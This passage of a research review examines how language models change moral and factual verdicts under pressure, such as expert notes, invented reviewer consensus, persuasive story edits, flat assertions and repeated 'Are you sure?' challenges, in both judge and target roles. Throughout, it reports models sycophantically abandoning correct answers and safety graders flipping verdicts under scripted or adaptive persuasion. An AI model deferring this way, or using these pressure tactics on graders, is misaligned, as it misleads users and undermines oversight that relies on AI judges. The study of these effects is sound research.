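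They calculate two rates and a ratio:

Harmful compliance rate = P(final answer is wrong, given that the first was right and the note endorses the wrong option)

Beneficial compliance rate = P(final answer is right, given that the first was wrong and the note endorses the right option)

Compliance asymmetry = beneficial rate / harmful rate

On the moral questions, "right" means that the answer matches the ETHICS label. With the strongest notes, the nine models together gave these results:

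| Questions | Endorsed by | Harmful rate | Beneficial rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Experts | 32.8% | 44.1% | 1.35 |
| Factual | A majority | 26.8% | 40.4% | 1.51 |
| Moral | Experts | 40.2% | 38.8% | 0.96 |
| Moral | A majority | 34.3% | 34.6% | 1.01 |

Both rates cover cases where the note opposed the model's first answer, and they differ only in whether that answer was right. The models answered 69% of the factual questions correctly before seeing a note. A model that has learned a fact has some basis for resisting a false endorsement, while a wrong answer is more likely to be a guess, so it makes sense that expert notes changed wrong factual answers more often than right ones.

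On the moral questions, the models' first answers matched the labels 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. The labels therefore divide a model's answers into two groups that probably don't differ in anything the model responds to, and expert notes should change both at about the same rate. Even a model with stable, well-considered moral views would score close to 1 if those views were unrelated to the labels.

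Kim and Flanigan instead suggest that models learn morality largely from human opinion and social consensus, so an endorsement resembles the evidence they learned from. They also checked whether uncertainty could explain why misleading notes worked better on moral questions than on factual ones. The gap remained when a model gave its answer a probability above 90%, and when at least seven of the nine models agreed on a question.

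But the second check points to a possible problem with the moral questions. By Kim and Flanigan's counts, at least seven models agreed on 1,349 of the 2,000 questions, or 67%. If nine models answered by coin toss, at least seven would agree on only 18% of questions. Yet the models' answers to those 1,349 questions matched the label just 51% of the time. Many models may have favoured the same option letter. Each letter is labelled "right" on half of the questions, so this would produce agreement between models, high confidence and chance accuracy. This is a guess, but until someone rules it out, the ratio of 0.96 is weak evidence that models can't tell good moral advice from bad.

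The overall rate of change is more informative here than the ratio. Expert notes changed about 40% of the moral answers and majority notes about 34%, so citing experts instead of a majority added only about 5 points. Much of the effect may therefore come from having any endorsement, and some of it from instability. Comparing notes of different strengths doesn't separate the cues either, because the experts' standing and the assertiveness of the wording increase together. In the weakest authority note, credible reviewers "suggest" an option, while in the strongest, leading experts "definitively state" that it is the only correct one.

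The models differed widely in how often they abandoned their answers to the moral questions. With the strongest notes of both kinds combined, GPT-4o abandoned 13% of the answers that had matched the label, and GPT-4o mini abandoned 68%. Models with higher factual accuracy resisted misleading notes better on factual questions (a rank correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and the harmful rate) but not on moral ones (+0.03). Kim and Flanigan write that all nine models had a higher harmful rate on moral questions than on factual ones, but their table shows this for only seven.

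In their figures, susceptibility on factual questions is also a poor predictor of susceptibility on moral ones. The rank correlation between the models' harmful rates on the two subjects is 0.25. It rises to 0.62 without Llama 3.2 1B, which was the most easily misled model on facts and one of the least on moral questions. The notes and the procedure were the same for both subjects. Predicting moral persuasion from grading also involves a change of role, so it would be optimistic to expect a closer match.

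Asking the models for one or two sentences of reasoning first raised the average harmful rate on moral questions from 37% to 51%. For GPT-4o with authority notes, the rate rose from 10% to 32%, and to 56% when the model could reason at length. An instruction to judge independently of outside consensus cut the average harmful rate to 16%, but it reduced beneficial changes just as much. Hwang and colleagues found that graders also tended to become more biased when they reasoned step by step. The two roles are therefore similar in how they respond to a remedy, which is separate from the size of the authority effect.

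These experiments only partly put the model in the target role. The note comes before the question, no user disagrees with the model, and the prompt doesn't include the model's first answer. In the pharmacist case, this would mean asking the question in a new conversation, below a line saying that leading ethicists favour reporting. The model may be more likely to follow such a line than to reverse its answer when a user disagrees, or it may be less likely.

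### One sentence in the story

People who ask a model for moral advice usually tell the story themselves, and their account can contain a persuasive cue. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model make small changes to each post, then asked four other models who was at fault.

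Trivial surface edits, such as a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Six kinds of persuasive edit, such as a claim that friends took the narrator's side, changed 10.8%. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%, although the conflict stayed the same.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as mostly noise, because three runs on the original post disagreed in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. This probably overstates the noise, since it counts a post as unstable if any of the three runs differs, and a single repeat would depart from the usual verdict less often. Surface edits are a better baseline for the persuasive edits because they also alter the text slightly. Persuasive edits changed the verdict about 3 percentage points more often than surface edits did. The difference is clearest in GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four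 models, where persuasive edits changed 12.1% of verdicts and surface edits changed 7.3%.

The persuasive edits didn't always help the intended side. When the narrator reported that most people thought they had overreacted, blame for the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. When the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong, blame also rose, by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. The original ended with him asking whether he was wrong to do so, and the edited version ended with him saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

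Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. The extra blame may be a response to missing remorse rather than to confidence, because the edit changes more than tone. In the tea example, it removes the man's question about his own conduct, and in another post it deletes the narrator's admission that they felt bad about losing their temper. A narrator who claims to be innocent also has an obvious interest in the verdict, which a user arguing about the pharmacist normally does not have.

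Other persuasive edits add evidence. If the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, assigning more blame is reasonable. Friends' reported opinions, like Professor Marsh's endorsement, are harder to classify because they might reflect something the friends know.

When a model's verdicts on the original post were spread across several answers, the predicted chance of a flip was roughly twice as high as when they were nearly unanimous. This fits the claim that models are easier to persuade on items where their verdicts are unstable.

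The way the researchers asked for a verdict affected it more than any persuasive sentence did. Requiring an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. When the prompt contained only the story, with no request for a judgment, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. A grading prompt and a request for a moral verdict nearly always differ in format, so part of any gap between how much cues affect a model as judge and as target could come from that difference.

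### How far the argument asks the model to move

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, test models more directly as targets of persuasion. In each of their three studies, a model judges a moral dilemma on a seven-point scale, encounters a contrary view or social pressure, and judges the dilemma again. Study 1 uses 78 dilemmas and eight models, and varies how far the argument's position is from the model's own. Study 2 varies who supposedly holds the contrary view.

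In Study 1, the model is given the dilemma again, with a reminder of its first answer and an argument for a specific position on the seven-point scale. If 1 means a strong preference for silence and 7 a strong preference for reporting, a model that first answered 3 about the pharmacist is two points from an argument for 5 and four from an argument for 7. For most models, Wang and Koch recorded the probability of each of the seven answers. They also ran trials with only the reminder, to separate its effect from the argument's.

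One of their measures is how much of the gap the model closes. If the model's average answer moves from 3 to 4 after an argument for 7, it has closed a quarter of the gap. These are the averages for arguments that opposed the first answer:

| Model | Gap closed, 1–2 places away | Gap closed, 4–6 places away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 38% |
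| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% |

The drop is statistically significant in five of the eight models. Qwen 2.5 closed about the same share at both distances, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did the opposite of the rest. The models were also much less likely to adopt the exact position an argument recommended when that position was distant. Five models had a clearly identifiable threshold, which was between 2.3 and 4.5 places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost no probability to recommended answers more than about four places away.

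But a model that closes a smaller share of a larger gap can still move about as far. Multiplying the shares by the typical distances suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved roughly 0.8 places for near arguments and 0.6 for distant ones, while GPT-5.4-mini moved about 0.8 and 1.2. So distant arguments may still shift the model's position, even though the model rarely adopts the position they recommend.

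Distance also tends to increase with the firmness of the first verdict. A model that starts at one end of the scale is far from every opposing argument, so the nearby arguments are mostly tested against mild verdicts. Wang and Koch adjusted for firmness in a separate analysis of how much probability moved to the recommended answer. Greater distance still reduced that shift in seven of the eight models, significantly in five. Differences in argument quality don't seem to explain the pattern either, since it largely remained when they adjusted for a grader's ratings of each argument.

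To see whether the pattern is specific to moral questions, Wang and Koch repeated the procedure with 17 factual questions and four models. Three of the four showed no significant effect of distance, and Qwen 3.7 Max didn't move towards the recommended answers at all. But Wang and Koch kept only questions on which every model was fairly sure of the correct answer, and didn't select the moral dilemmas that way. The contrast could therefore be due to certainty rather than morality, since the effect of arguments can't shrink with distance if they hardly move a model in the first place.

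The distance between a model's answer and the position being argued has no obvious counterpart when a model grades two texts without having stated a position. This distance also complicates any test of confident wording. "She should probably report it" corresponds to perhaps 5 on the scale, while "she must report it, and there is no serious case for silence" corresponds to 7. If the second sentence is less persuasive to a model that answered 3, the reason may be the assertive tone or the more extreme position. A fair test would keep the recommendation the same and change only how sure the speaker sounds.

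### Length and tone on their own

None of these studies tests the same argument with and without padding. Wang and Koch recorded the length of their arguments only to check that length didn't explain the effect of distance. In the 2024 study, extending the conversation from two turns to ten raised both measures only slightly, and longer conversations can also contain new reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added one irrelevant sentence to each post, which changed 8.1% of verdicts, about as many as their other trivial edits did. But one sentence is little padding for a long story, and it isn't part of an argument.

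The nearest evidence on longer arguments is from *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), which capped how much a persuading model could write. Longer texts were generally more persuasive, especially on objective questions. But as in the word-limit experiment by Khan and colleagues, the longer texts may also have contained more reasons. It is unclear whether padding alone would make an argument more persuasive, and whether it would do so when the target is a moral verdict.

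Existing studies cover tone no better. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) includes persuasion on moral problems, but the persuader is told to appeal either to information or to values, which changes the reasons themselves. *SWAY* (2026) is more suitable because it measures how the degree of commitment in a user's wording affects sycophancy. It needs neither an answer key nor a judge model, so it would work for cases like the pharmacist's.

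| Cue | When a model grades | When its own moral verdict is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padding changed 2 to 11 verdicts per 100 beyond chance (Ye and colleagues). The direction varies between judges. | Empty: no experiment found that varies only length. Nearest: longer texts persuade more, but may contain more reasons (*Reasoning or Rambling?*). |
| Authority | GPT-4o chose an explanation 18 points more often when the expert label was on it than when the labels were swapped (Marioriyad and colleagues), but scored wrong mathematics slightly lower with an expert's approval (Hwang and colleagues). | Partly filled: strong expert notes changed about 40% of answers, and majority notes about 34% (Kim and Flanigan). The notes contain no argument, and their strongest form is also the most assertive. |
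| Confident wording | Most judges accept fewer hedged answers. Phrases that signal certainty add little to plain wording. | Empty: no experiment found that varies only tone. Nearest: self-justification raised blame for the narrator by 1.9 points, but the edit could also remove signs of doubt or remorse (van Nuenen and Sachdeva). |

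## Comparisons of the same model in both roles

The two columns of that table come from different experiments, with different models, questions and arguments, and any of these differences could explain a gap between them. A fairer test gives one model the same argument twice, once to judge and once as an objection to an answer it has already given. The closest experiments use multiple-choice questions and legal cases, so they provide little direct evidence about moral verdicts, but they can show whether a model's behaviour in one role predicts its behaviour in the other at all.

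### One argument, judged and sent as a rebuttal

Kim and Khashabi took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets. One covers common sense, one logic, one medicine, and two a wide range of academic subjects. Eight models answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. When two models disagreed, Kim and Khashabi used one model's reasoning to challenge the other's answer, so each argument supported an answer that the model had given itself. The challenged model was right in about half of the pairs, and the challenger was right in the rest.

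In one question, a person dismisses an argument with a sarcastic "Yeah, right", and the models must name the fallacy. Llama 4 Maverick answered "appeal to indignation" and DeepSeek V3 answered "horse laugh", meaning ridicule in place of a reply. As the judge, Llama receives the question and both models' reasoning and must say which is correct, without being told that one is its own. As the target, Llama's answer is already in the conversation, and DeepSeek's reasoning is the user's next message. Kim and Khashabi call this version the full rebuttal.

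On average, the models chose the other answer in 43.6% of cases as judges and in 56.1% when given a full rebuttal in conversation. Seven of the eight chose it more often in conversation. GPT-4o mini did the opposite, choosing it in 46.1% of cases as a judge and 37.6% under rebuttal. The gap was between 24 and 30 percentage points for the three Llama models but averaged about 4 for the other five, and DeepSeek V3's was small enough to be due to chance. The overall average therefore reflects the Llama models more than a general effect of conversation.

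A model that judged every pair perfectly would still accept the other answer about half the time, because that answer is right about half the time. Kim and Khashabi therefore also calculate a correction rate, which is the rate of corrective flips minus the rate of corrupting flips. A model scores zero if it accepts every challenge, rejects every challenge or decides by coin toss. Models averaged 24.6 points as judges and 21.1 under full rebuttal. Moving from judging to conversation raised the acceptance of right answers from 56% to 66% and of wrong ones from 31% to 45%.

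The difference between the two roles is clearest in Llama 3.3 70B. As a judge, it accepted 70% of the right counterarguments and 43% of the wrong ones. When a user sent the same counterarguments in conversation, it accepted 92% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. It therefore corrected more of its mistakes in conversation, but it also gave up most of its correct answers when challenged.

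### How much of it is the reasoning?

Kim and Khashabi also varied what the user's message contained. In one version they deleted half the sentences from the challenger's reasoning and marked the gap with dots, and in another they kept only the final answer. Average acceptance fell from 56.1% with the full reasoning to 43.3% with half of it and 24.1% with only the answer. Acceptance fell at each step for all eight models.

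The shorter messages also contain fewer reasons, so this result isn't evidence of verbosity bias. Rebuttals that a separate grader scored higher succeeded more often, so the models were responding at least partly to substance.

But acceptance rose to 84.5% when the user just wrote "The answer should be C", with no explanation. This message and the answer-only rebuttal give the model the same information, but their acceptance rates differ by 60 points. The answer-only rebuttal includes a request to assess the answer and take the model's own earlier analysis into account, which may encourage the model to keep its original answer. Without that request, a model might take "The answer should be C" as a correction to apply rather than a claim to evaluate.

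A more tentative message, "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", succeeded 53.8% of the time. The 31-point gap between it and the flat assertion is the experiment's closest evidence of a confidence effect in the target role. But the tentative message also invites the model to check its answer, so the gap may not be due to confidence alone. Among graders, phrases that signal certainty added little to plain wording. Kim and Khashabi never varied the tone of the arguments that the judges read, so their experiment can't show whether tone matters more once a model has an answer to defend.

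They describe the flat assertion as inducing sycophancy indiscriminately, since its correction rate was only 17.1 points. The small difference is partly a ceiling effect, because models accepted the assertion 93% of the time when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, which left little room for a larger one. In odds, these averages are about 13 to 1 and 3 to 1, a ratio of roughly 4, compared with about 2.4 for full rebuttals and 2.8 for judges. The models could still tell right assertions from wrong ones to some extent, but a user who was wrong could get them to abandon three quarters of their correct answers with one short sentence.

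### What carries over between the roles

The table gives the share of cases in which each model accepted the other answer. The "one objection" column is for a short remark that points out where the two lines of reasoning diverge but doesn't state the proposed answer. Kim and Khashabi do not report correlations between the roles, so the bottom row is calculated from their percentages.

| Model | As judge | Full reasoning | Half the reasoning | Answer only | "Are you sure?" | One objection | "The answer should be" |
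|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 36.2% | 17.4% | 15.9% | 21.6% | 49.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.0% | 34.4% | 22.7% | 9.1% | 35.0% | 45.4% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.7% | 36.5% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 43.5% | 50.4% | 83.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.6% | 65.1% | 57.1% | 49.0% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.1% | 37.6% | 17.4% | 4.2% | 25.3% | 26.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.4% | 77.9% | 64.5% | 37.7% | 91.9% | 71.8% | 98.1% |
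| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 86.0% | 72.4% | 49.6% | 93.9% | 68.9% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.1% | 74.6% | 63.9% | 19.4% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 93.9% |
| Rank correlation with judge column | – | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

For full rebuttals, the models' order is nearly the same in both roles. The rank correlation is 0.88, and shuffling the ranks at random would produce one at least that high less than 1% of the time. The Pearson correlation, which uses the percentages themselves, is about 0.83. With only eight models, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.31 to 0.97, so the relationship could be anything from modest to almost perfect. The interval is also calculated as if the models were independent, although four come from OpenAI and three from the Llama family.

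The correlation is weaker for messages that share less with what the judge read. It is still 0.76 for the flat assertion but only 0.45 for the answer-only rebuttal, which could easily be due to chance. It is 0.05 for the single objection, mostly because GPT-4.1 nano accepted the most as a judge but the least in response to the objection. Without that model, the correlation is 0.57. Perhaps this small model often failed to work out which answer the objection pointed to.

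The correlation for full rebuttals could also be high because each model faced the same opposing arguments in both roles. A model whose opponents happened to write good arguments would accept more of them both times. Kim and Khashabi acknowledge that weaker models were more likely to face stronger opponents. Calculating the correlation separately for right and wrong first answers removes some of this effect. The correlation then falls to 0.74 when the first answer was right (corrupting flips) and 0.63 when it was wrong (corrective flips).

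#### A readiness to accept is not a cue effect

In these figures, a general readiness to accept the other answer carries over between the two roles. Models can differ in that readiness even if no cue affects any of them, so the correlation gives no information about cue biases. To test whether a cue bias carries over, Kim and Khashabi would have needed to add the cue to some of the arguments in the judge role and measure how much acceptance changed.

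They did vary the wording in the target role, so half of the test is possible. Subtracting each model's acceptance of "Are you sure?" from its acceptance of the flat assertion gives a rough estimate of the effect of assertive wording. For the five models outside the Llama family, this effect is between 40 and 46 points, although their acceptance as judges ranges from 27% to 66%. Among these five, knowing how often a model accepts arguments as a judge would not help estimate how much an assertive tone sways it. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between acceptance as a judge and this effect is −0.14, but the Llama figures are hard to interpret because two of those models already accepted over 90% of the tentative messages and could hardly accept more.

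Models' ability to tell good challenges from bad ones also carries over from judging to conversation less well than their readiness to accept challenges. The rank correlation between the models' correction rates as judges and under full rebuttal is about 0.48. Llama 3.3 70B is the main exception, with 26 points as a judge and 11 in conversation, so a developer who tested it only as a judge would have found it fairly discerning.

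More recent models differ in a similar way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) added a claim to factual questions and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the claims were right and half wrong, and each contradicted the model's first answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but also much less likely to accept a correction from a trustworthy source.

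Shapira and colleagues note that such differences might only reflect how strongly each model holds its first answer, so they also changed one model at a time, for instance by instructing it not to defer to the user. Deference to the trustworthy source fell along with deference to the user, with correlations of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones. All of these results come from models that answer questions themselves, so they show that a model's readiness to update carries over from one speaker to another, but they don't show that it carries over from judging to being persuaded.

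Every question in these two studies has a right answer, so a model that knows it has a reason to reject a bad challenge in either role. The pharmacist case lacks this source of agreement between the roles. Kim and Flanigan also found that a model's susceptibility on factual questions poorly predicted its susceptibility on moral ones. A readiness to accept counterarguments would therefore have to carry over from factual to moral questions as well as from one role to the other.

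### What changes along with the role

Kim and Khashabi's design changes several things at once when a model moves from judging to defending its answer. The counterargument arrives in a later message instead of beside the original answer, the original answer is now the model's own, and the disagreement comes from a user. The instructions also differ. The judge must analyse both lines of reasoning before deciding, while the target must reply with only a letter. Kim and Khashabi attribute the gap to conversational framing, but part of it might arise because the target can't write out its reasoning before answering. The size of that part is hard to guess, since asking for reasoning first has helped in some experiments and made models easier to mislead in others.

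Other studies have varied some of these elements separately. Order alone has a moderate effect. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it, with the text otherwise identical, made five models up to 9.9 percentage points more likely to go along with the claim. A user's rebuttal always comes last, so the same effect may make it more persuasive.

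A model is usually less likely to change its earlier answer when it can see it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models that received advice changed their answers in 17.2% of cases when their first answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden. Wang and Koch found something similar on moral dilemmas in their second study. They put a position in the prompt and described it as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. The position generally influenced models more when it was described as their own. If commitment works this way in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, it should make models accept less in conversation. Most models accepted more, so something else about the conversation must outweigh it.

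An obvious possible factor is whether a claim comes from the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agree with wrong claims considerably more often when the claim begins "I believe" than when it begins "They believe". Shapira and colleagues also found that an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

The two studies disagree about authority. *When Truth Is Overridden* concludes that a user's claimed expertise makes no consistent difference, while Shapira and colleagues found that credible outside sources moved models far more than users did. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. These findings may not conflict, because a user who claims to be an expert is making one more unsupported claim, whereas a textbook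 or a lookup tool has presumably been right before. Professor Marsh falls between the two, because a user reports her opinion but she is not the user.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users in order to please them. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. This makes it less likely that the gap between the judge and target roles arises because a model gives way only when the user will see its answer. However, the experiment didn't compare the two roles directly, since the model was answering the question itself in both conditions.

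### Debaters and judges

Debates between models offer another comparison, because the same model can be a debater with an answer to defend or the judge who picks the winner. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran such debates on academic and common-sense questions with Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In one format, the debaters read each other's answers and revised their own over five rounds. In the other, a judge read the debate and had to choose one debater's answer.

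Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. Among cases in which the debaters disagree and at least one is right, it is the share that don't end with all the debaters, or the judge if there is one, on the right answer. Qwen was always the judge, so only the debates between two copies of Qwen compare one model in both roles. Without a judge, the rate was 63% on the academic questions and 82% on the common-sense ones. With a judge, it was 46% and 41%.

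These results suggest that a model does better as a judge than as a debater, but the measure exaggerates the difference. It counts a debate as a collapse if the two debaters still disagree after five rounds, even if the one who was right never gave in. A judge has to choose, so it can't fail this way. In the debates among three copies of Qwen, the judge's advantage disappeared, with collapse rates of 32% and 43% without a judge and 36% and 50% with one.

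Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate how far each debater or judge echoed others instead of reasoning independently. Debaters with higher ratings abandoned right answers more often (a correlation of 0.90), and judges with higher ratings picked wrong answers more often (0.64). Both correlations relate a model's rating to its errors in the same role, so neither shows whether a model's biases as a judge predict how easily it is persuaded. The correlation for debaters is also somewhat circular, because GPT-5 mini looked for debaters who changed their answers to match others, and abandoning a right answer means changing it.

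In a more informative experiment, Yao and colleagues gave models personas on an eight-step scale, from a "troublemaker" who disagrees readily to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. Changing the debaters' personas altered debate accuracy by up to 5.9 percentage points. Changing the judge's persona made little difference, and accuracy on common-sense questions stayed around 86% to 87% in the debates that mixed the two models. An instruction to be agreeable thus seems to affect a model more when it has its own answer to give up. However, a judge can affect the result only when the debaters disagree, so even a large change in its behaviour might barely affect overall accuracy.

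In their third study, Wang and Koch had models deliberate about moral dilemmas without a separate judge. One copy of a model gave its verdict, read arguments from three other copies and answered again. The more capable models kept their verdicts when two of the three copies opposed them but gave way when all three did. One model became firmer in its original view when one of the three agreed with it. This resembles how people respond to group pressure. A model's resistance to one opponent may therefore not predict its resistance to several, even when its role stays the same.

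### Two advocates or one

Suttle and Lillis used 15 contested appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. These cases are closer to moral dilemmas than multiple-choice questions are. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty model set-ups then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. The set-ups were mostly ten models, or pairs of related models, at two levels of reasoning.

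Suttle and Lillis calculate the advocates' influence on the outcome as follows, for two advocates who meet n times:

Pairwise persuadability = |wins of the first − wins of the second| / 2n

Each advocate argues a randomly assigned side in each case, so a decision-maker unaffected by the arguments should let each win about half the time and score 0. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the score is 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. When the advocates were not given the arguments from the real case, the twenty set-ups scored between 0.09 and 0.20, averaged over all pairs of advocates. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to 90% of the time.

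Suttle and Lillis then tested the same models with only one advocate. Each model first decided a case without any arguments, then read an argument for the opposite result. In one version, the argument came in a fresh prompt that didn't mention the earlier decision. In the other, it came as the user's reply in a conversation that contained the decision. The reply version puts the model in the target role, while the two-advocate version matches the judge role because the model has no position of its own to defend.

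A model's persuadability with two advocates does not predict how often it gives up its own decision. The rank correlation across the twenty set-ups, calculated from the published tables, is 0.03. For example, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score with two advocates, 0.09, and Gemini 3 Pro scored only slightly higher, at 0.11. But when one advocate argued against the model's earlier decision, GPT-5 nano reversed itself 77% of the time, while a slightly newer version of Gemini did so about 10% of the time.

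Suttle and Lillis explain this by noting that a low score with two advocates can have opposite causes. A model may keep to its own view of the case, or it may be unable to tell which argument is better and choose more or less at random. With one advocate, there is nothing to compare, and a weak model can accept whatever it reads. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to use a judging score to predict how easily a model is persuaded. A grader that seems unaffected by an expert's name may be disregarding it, or may score too erratically for the name to make a measurable difference.

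A different measure from the same study is a much better predictor of whether a model gives up an earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments and counted how often the model then decided for the other side. Gemini did so in 11% of trials, and GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning in 58%. Across the set-ups, the rank correlation between these reversals and giving up an earlier decision is 0.71. The correlation is 0.68 for the size of a model's consistent lean towards the first or second party, which is position bias in the strict sense.

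This is the best evidence so far that a bias of judges predicts which models are easily persuaded, but it is weaker than the correlation makes it look. The set-ups come in closely related pairs, though averaging each pair still gives a correlation of 0.72 for reversals. A more serious worry is that all the challenges opposed the first decision, so a model that changes its answer through ordinary instability is counted as persuaded. Even without arguments, Magistral Small gave its usual answer only 71% of the time. Instability can't explain the whole result, since inconsistency without arguments correlates at only 0.44 with giving up a decision. General ability might explain it, because the large closed models from Google and OpenAI were both the least affected by order and the hardest to persuade. Position bias also has no counterpart in a conversation, so this correlation can't show that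 a model responds to the same cue in both roles.

The study also found that presenting an argument as a user's reply to a model's own decision made some models more likely to change that decision and others less likely. On average, the set-ups changed their decision in 55% of cases when they read the argument in a fresh prompt and in 59% when it was a reply. The rate rose from 11% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget and from 29% to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. It fell from 19% to 6% for GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, and it also fell for DeepSeek's and the larger Qwen models. A test that leaves out the model's earlier decision would therefore badly underestimate how easily a user can change Claude's decisions and overestimate how easily a user can change GPT-5.1's.

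#### Did the arguments win on substance?

Suttle and Lillis also tested what made an argument win when both sides had an advocate. They had two copies of the same advocate argue against each other and gave one a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with 51% to 68% of decisions, though only one result was statistically significant by itself. Content therefore mattered somewhat. But GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive advocate to the models, and two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments did not rate it as poorly. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, so their judgments aren't a reliable standard either.

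The study's closest measure to length is the number of separate points in an argument, though a preference for more points is not strictly verbosity bias, because a separate point is a reason rather than padding. Fifteen of the twenty set-ups decided more often for the advocate who made more points, and the difference was statistically significant in all four Qwen set-ups and one of GPT-5 nano's. Both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning decided significantly more often for the advocate who made fewer. Suttle and Lillis report the effect of the number of points only for cases with two advocates. The one-sided trials could have shown whether the models that favour more points in those cases are also more easily moved by them when defending a decision.

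## Judges challenged after they have given a verdict

Users can also challenge a model's verdict when it is acting as a grader. For example, the model may say that the argument for silence is better, and a user may reply that the other one is clearly stronger. In Kim and Khashabi's comparison, the instructions changed along with the role. A challenged grader keeps the same task, so researchers can use the same texts to measure both how easily a trivial change in the prompt alters its verdict and how easily an objection does.

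### Six levels of pressure

The largest experiment of this kind is *Jagged Judges*, from August 2026, in which Meta researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google on six datasets. The models judged whether a chatbot's reply was safe in three datasets, whether a statement was toxic in one, and whether a person or a machine wrote a text in another. The sixth contains replies to political questions, which the models graded once for hedging and once for refusing to help. Each of these seven kinds of grading had a two-way version, such as safe or unsafe, and a five-point version, for 14 tasks in total. Deciding whether a reply is harmful involves values, but the models did so by applying written criteria to somebody else's words. In none of the tasks did they have to give their own view of a moral dilemma.

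The researchers recorded each judge's first verdict and then ran three families of tests. The first measures mechanical consistency, without giving the judge new information. The researchers repeated the same prompt ten times, repeated it ten more times with a random string of characters that the judge was told to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments about the text. In the second family they challenged the judge once, and in the third they kept up the pressure for ten messages. The challenges come in six levels, and the table shows the share of verdicts that flipped, averaged over judges and datasets.

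| Level | What the user sends | Two-way: 1 message | Two-way: 10 messages | Five-point: 1 message | Five-point: 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mild doubt | "Are you sure?" and a request to reconsider | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| 2. Counterargument | The user's disagreement, with an argument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| 3. Expert authority | An argument credited to an expert with 15 years' experience | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
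| 4. Invented consensus | Three arguments credited to three independent reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| 5. Mixture | Levels 1 to 4 in random order | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| 6. Adaptive persuader | Messages from another model that reads the whole conversation | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The mechanical tests changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The headline figures are much higher for scripted pushback (25% to 71%) and the adaptive persuader (62% to 91%). The abstract presents these ranges as applying to every model, but they match the spread across tasks in the detailed results. Invented consensus flipped 25% of the two-way toxicity verdicts and 71% of the two-way verdicts on who wrote a text, averaged over all nine judges. The headline figures for the adaptive persuader also count a verdict as flipped if any of three persuading models succeeded,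 while the lower figures in the table appear to average the three.

The models differed widely in how often they gave up a verdict after the first message. Averaged over levels 1 to 4, GPT-5 gave up 32% of its verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up 7%, only slightly more than it changed under the mechanical tests.

#### What the expert and the argument add

After one message, a real counterargument flipped about 5 percentage points more verdicts than "Are you sure?" on both scales. After ten rounds, "Are you sure?" had flipped slightly more two-way verdicts than the counterargument, 26.7% against 24.0%. A user who keeps asking can therefore flip as many verdicts as one who gives reasons, so flip rates after a long conversation are a poor measure of how convincing the arguments were.

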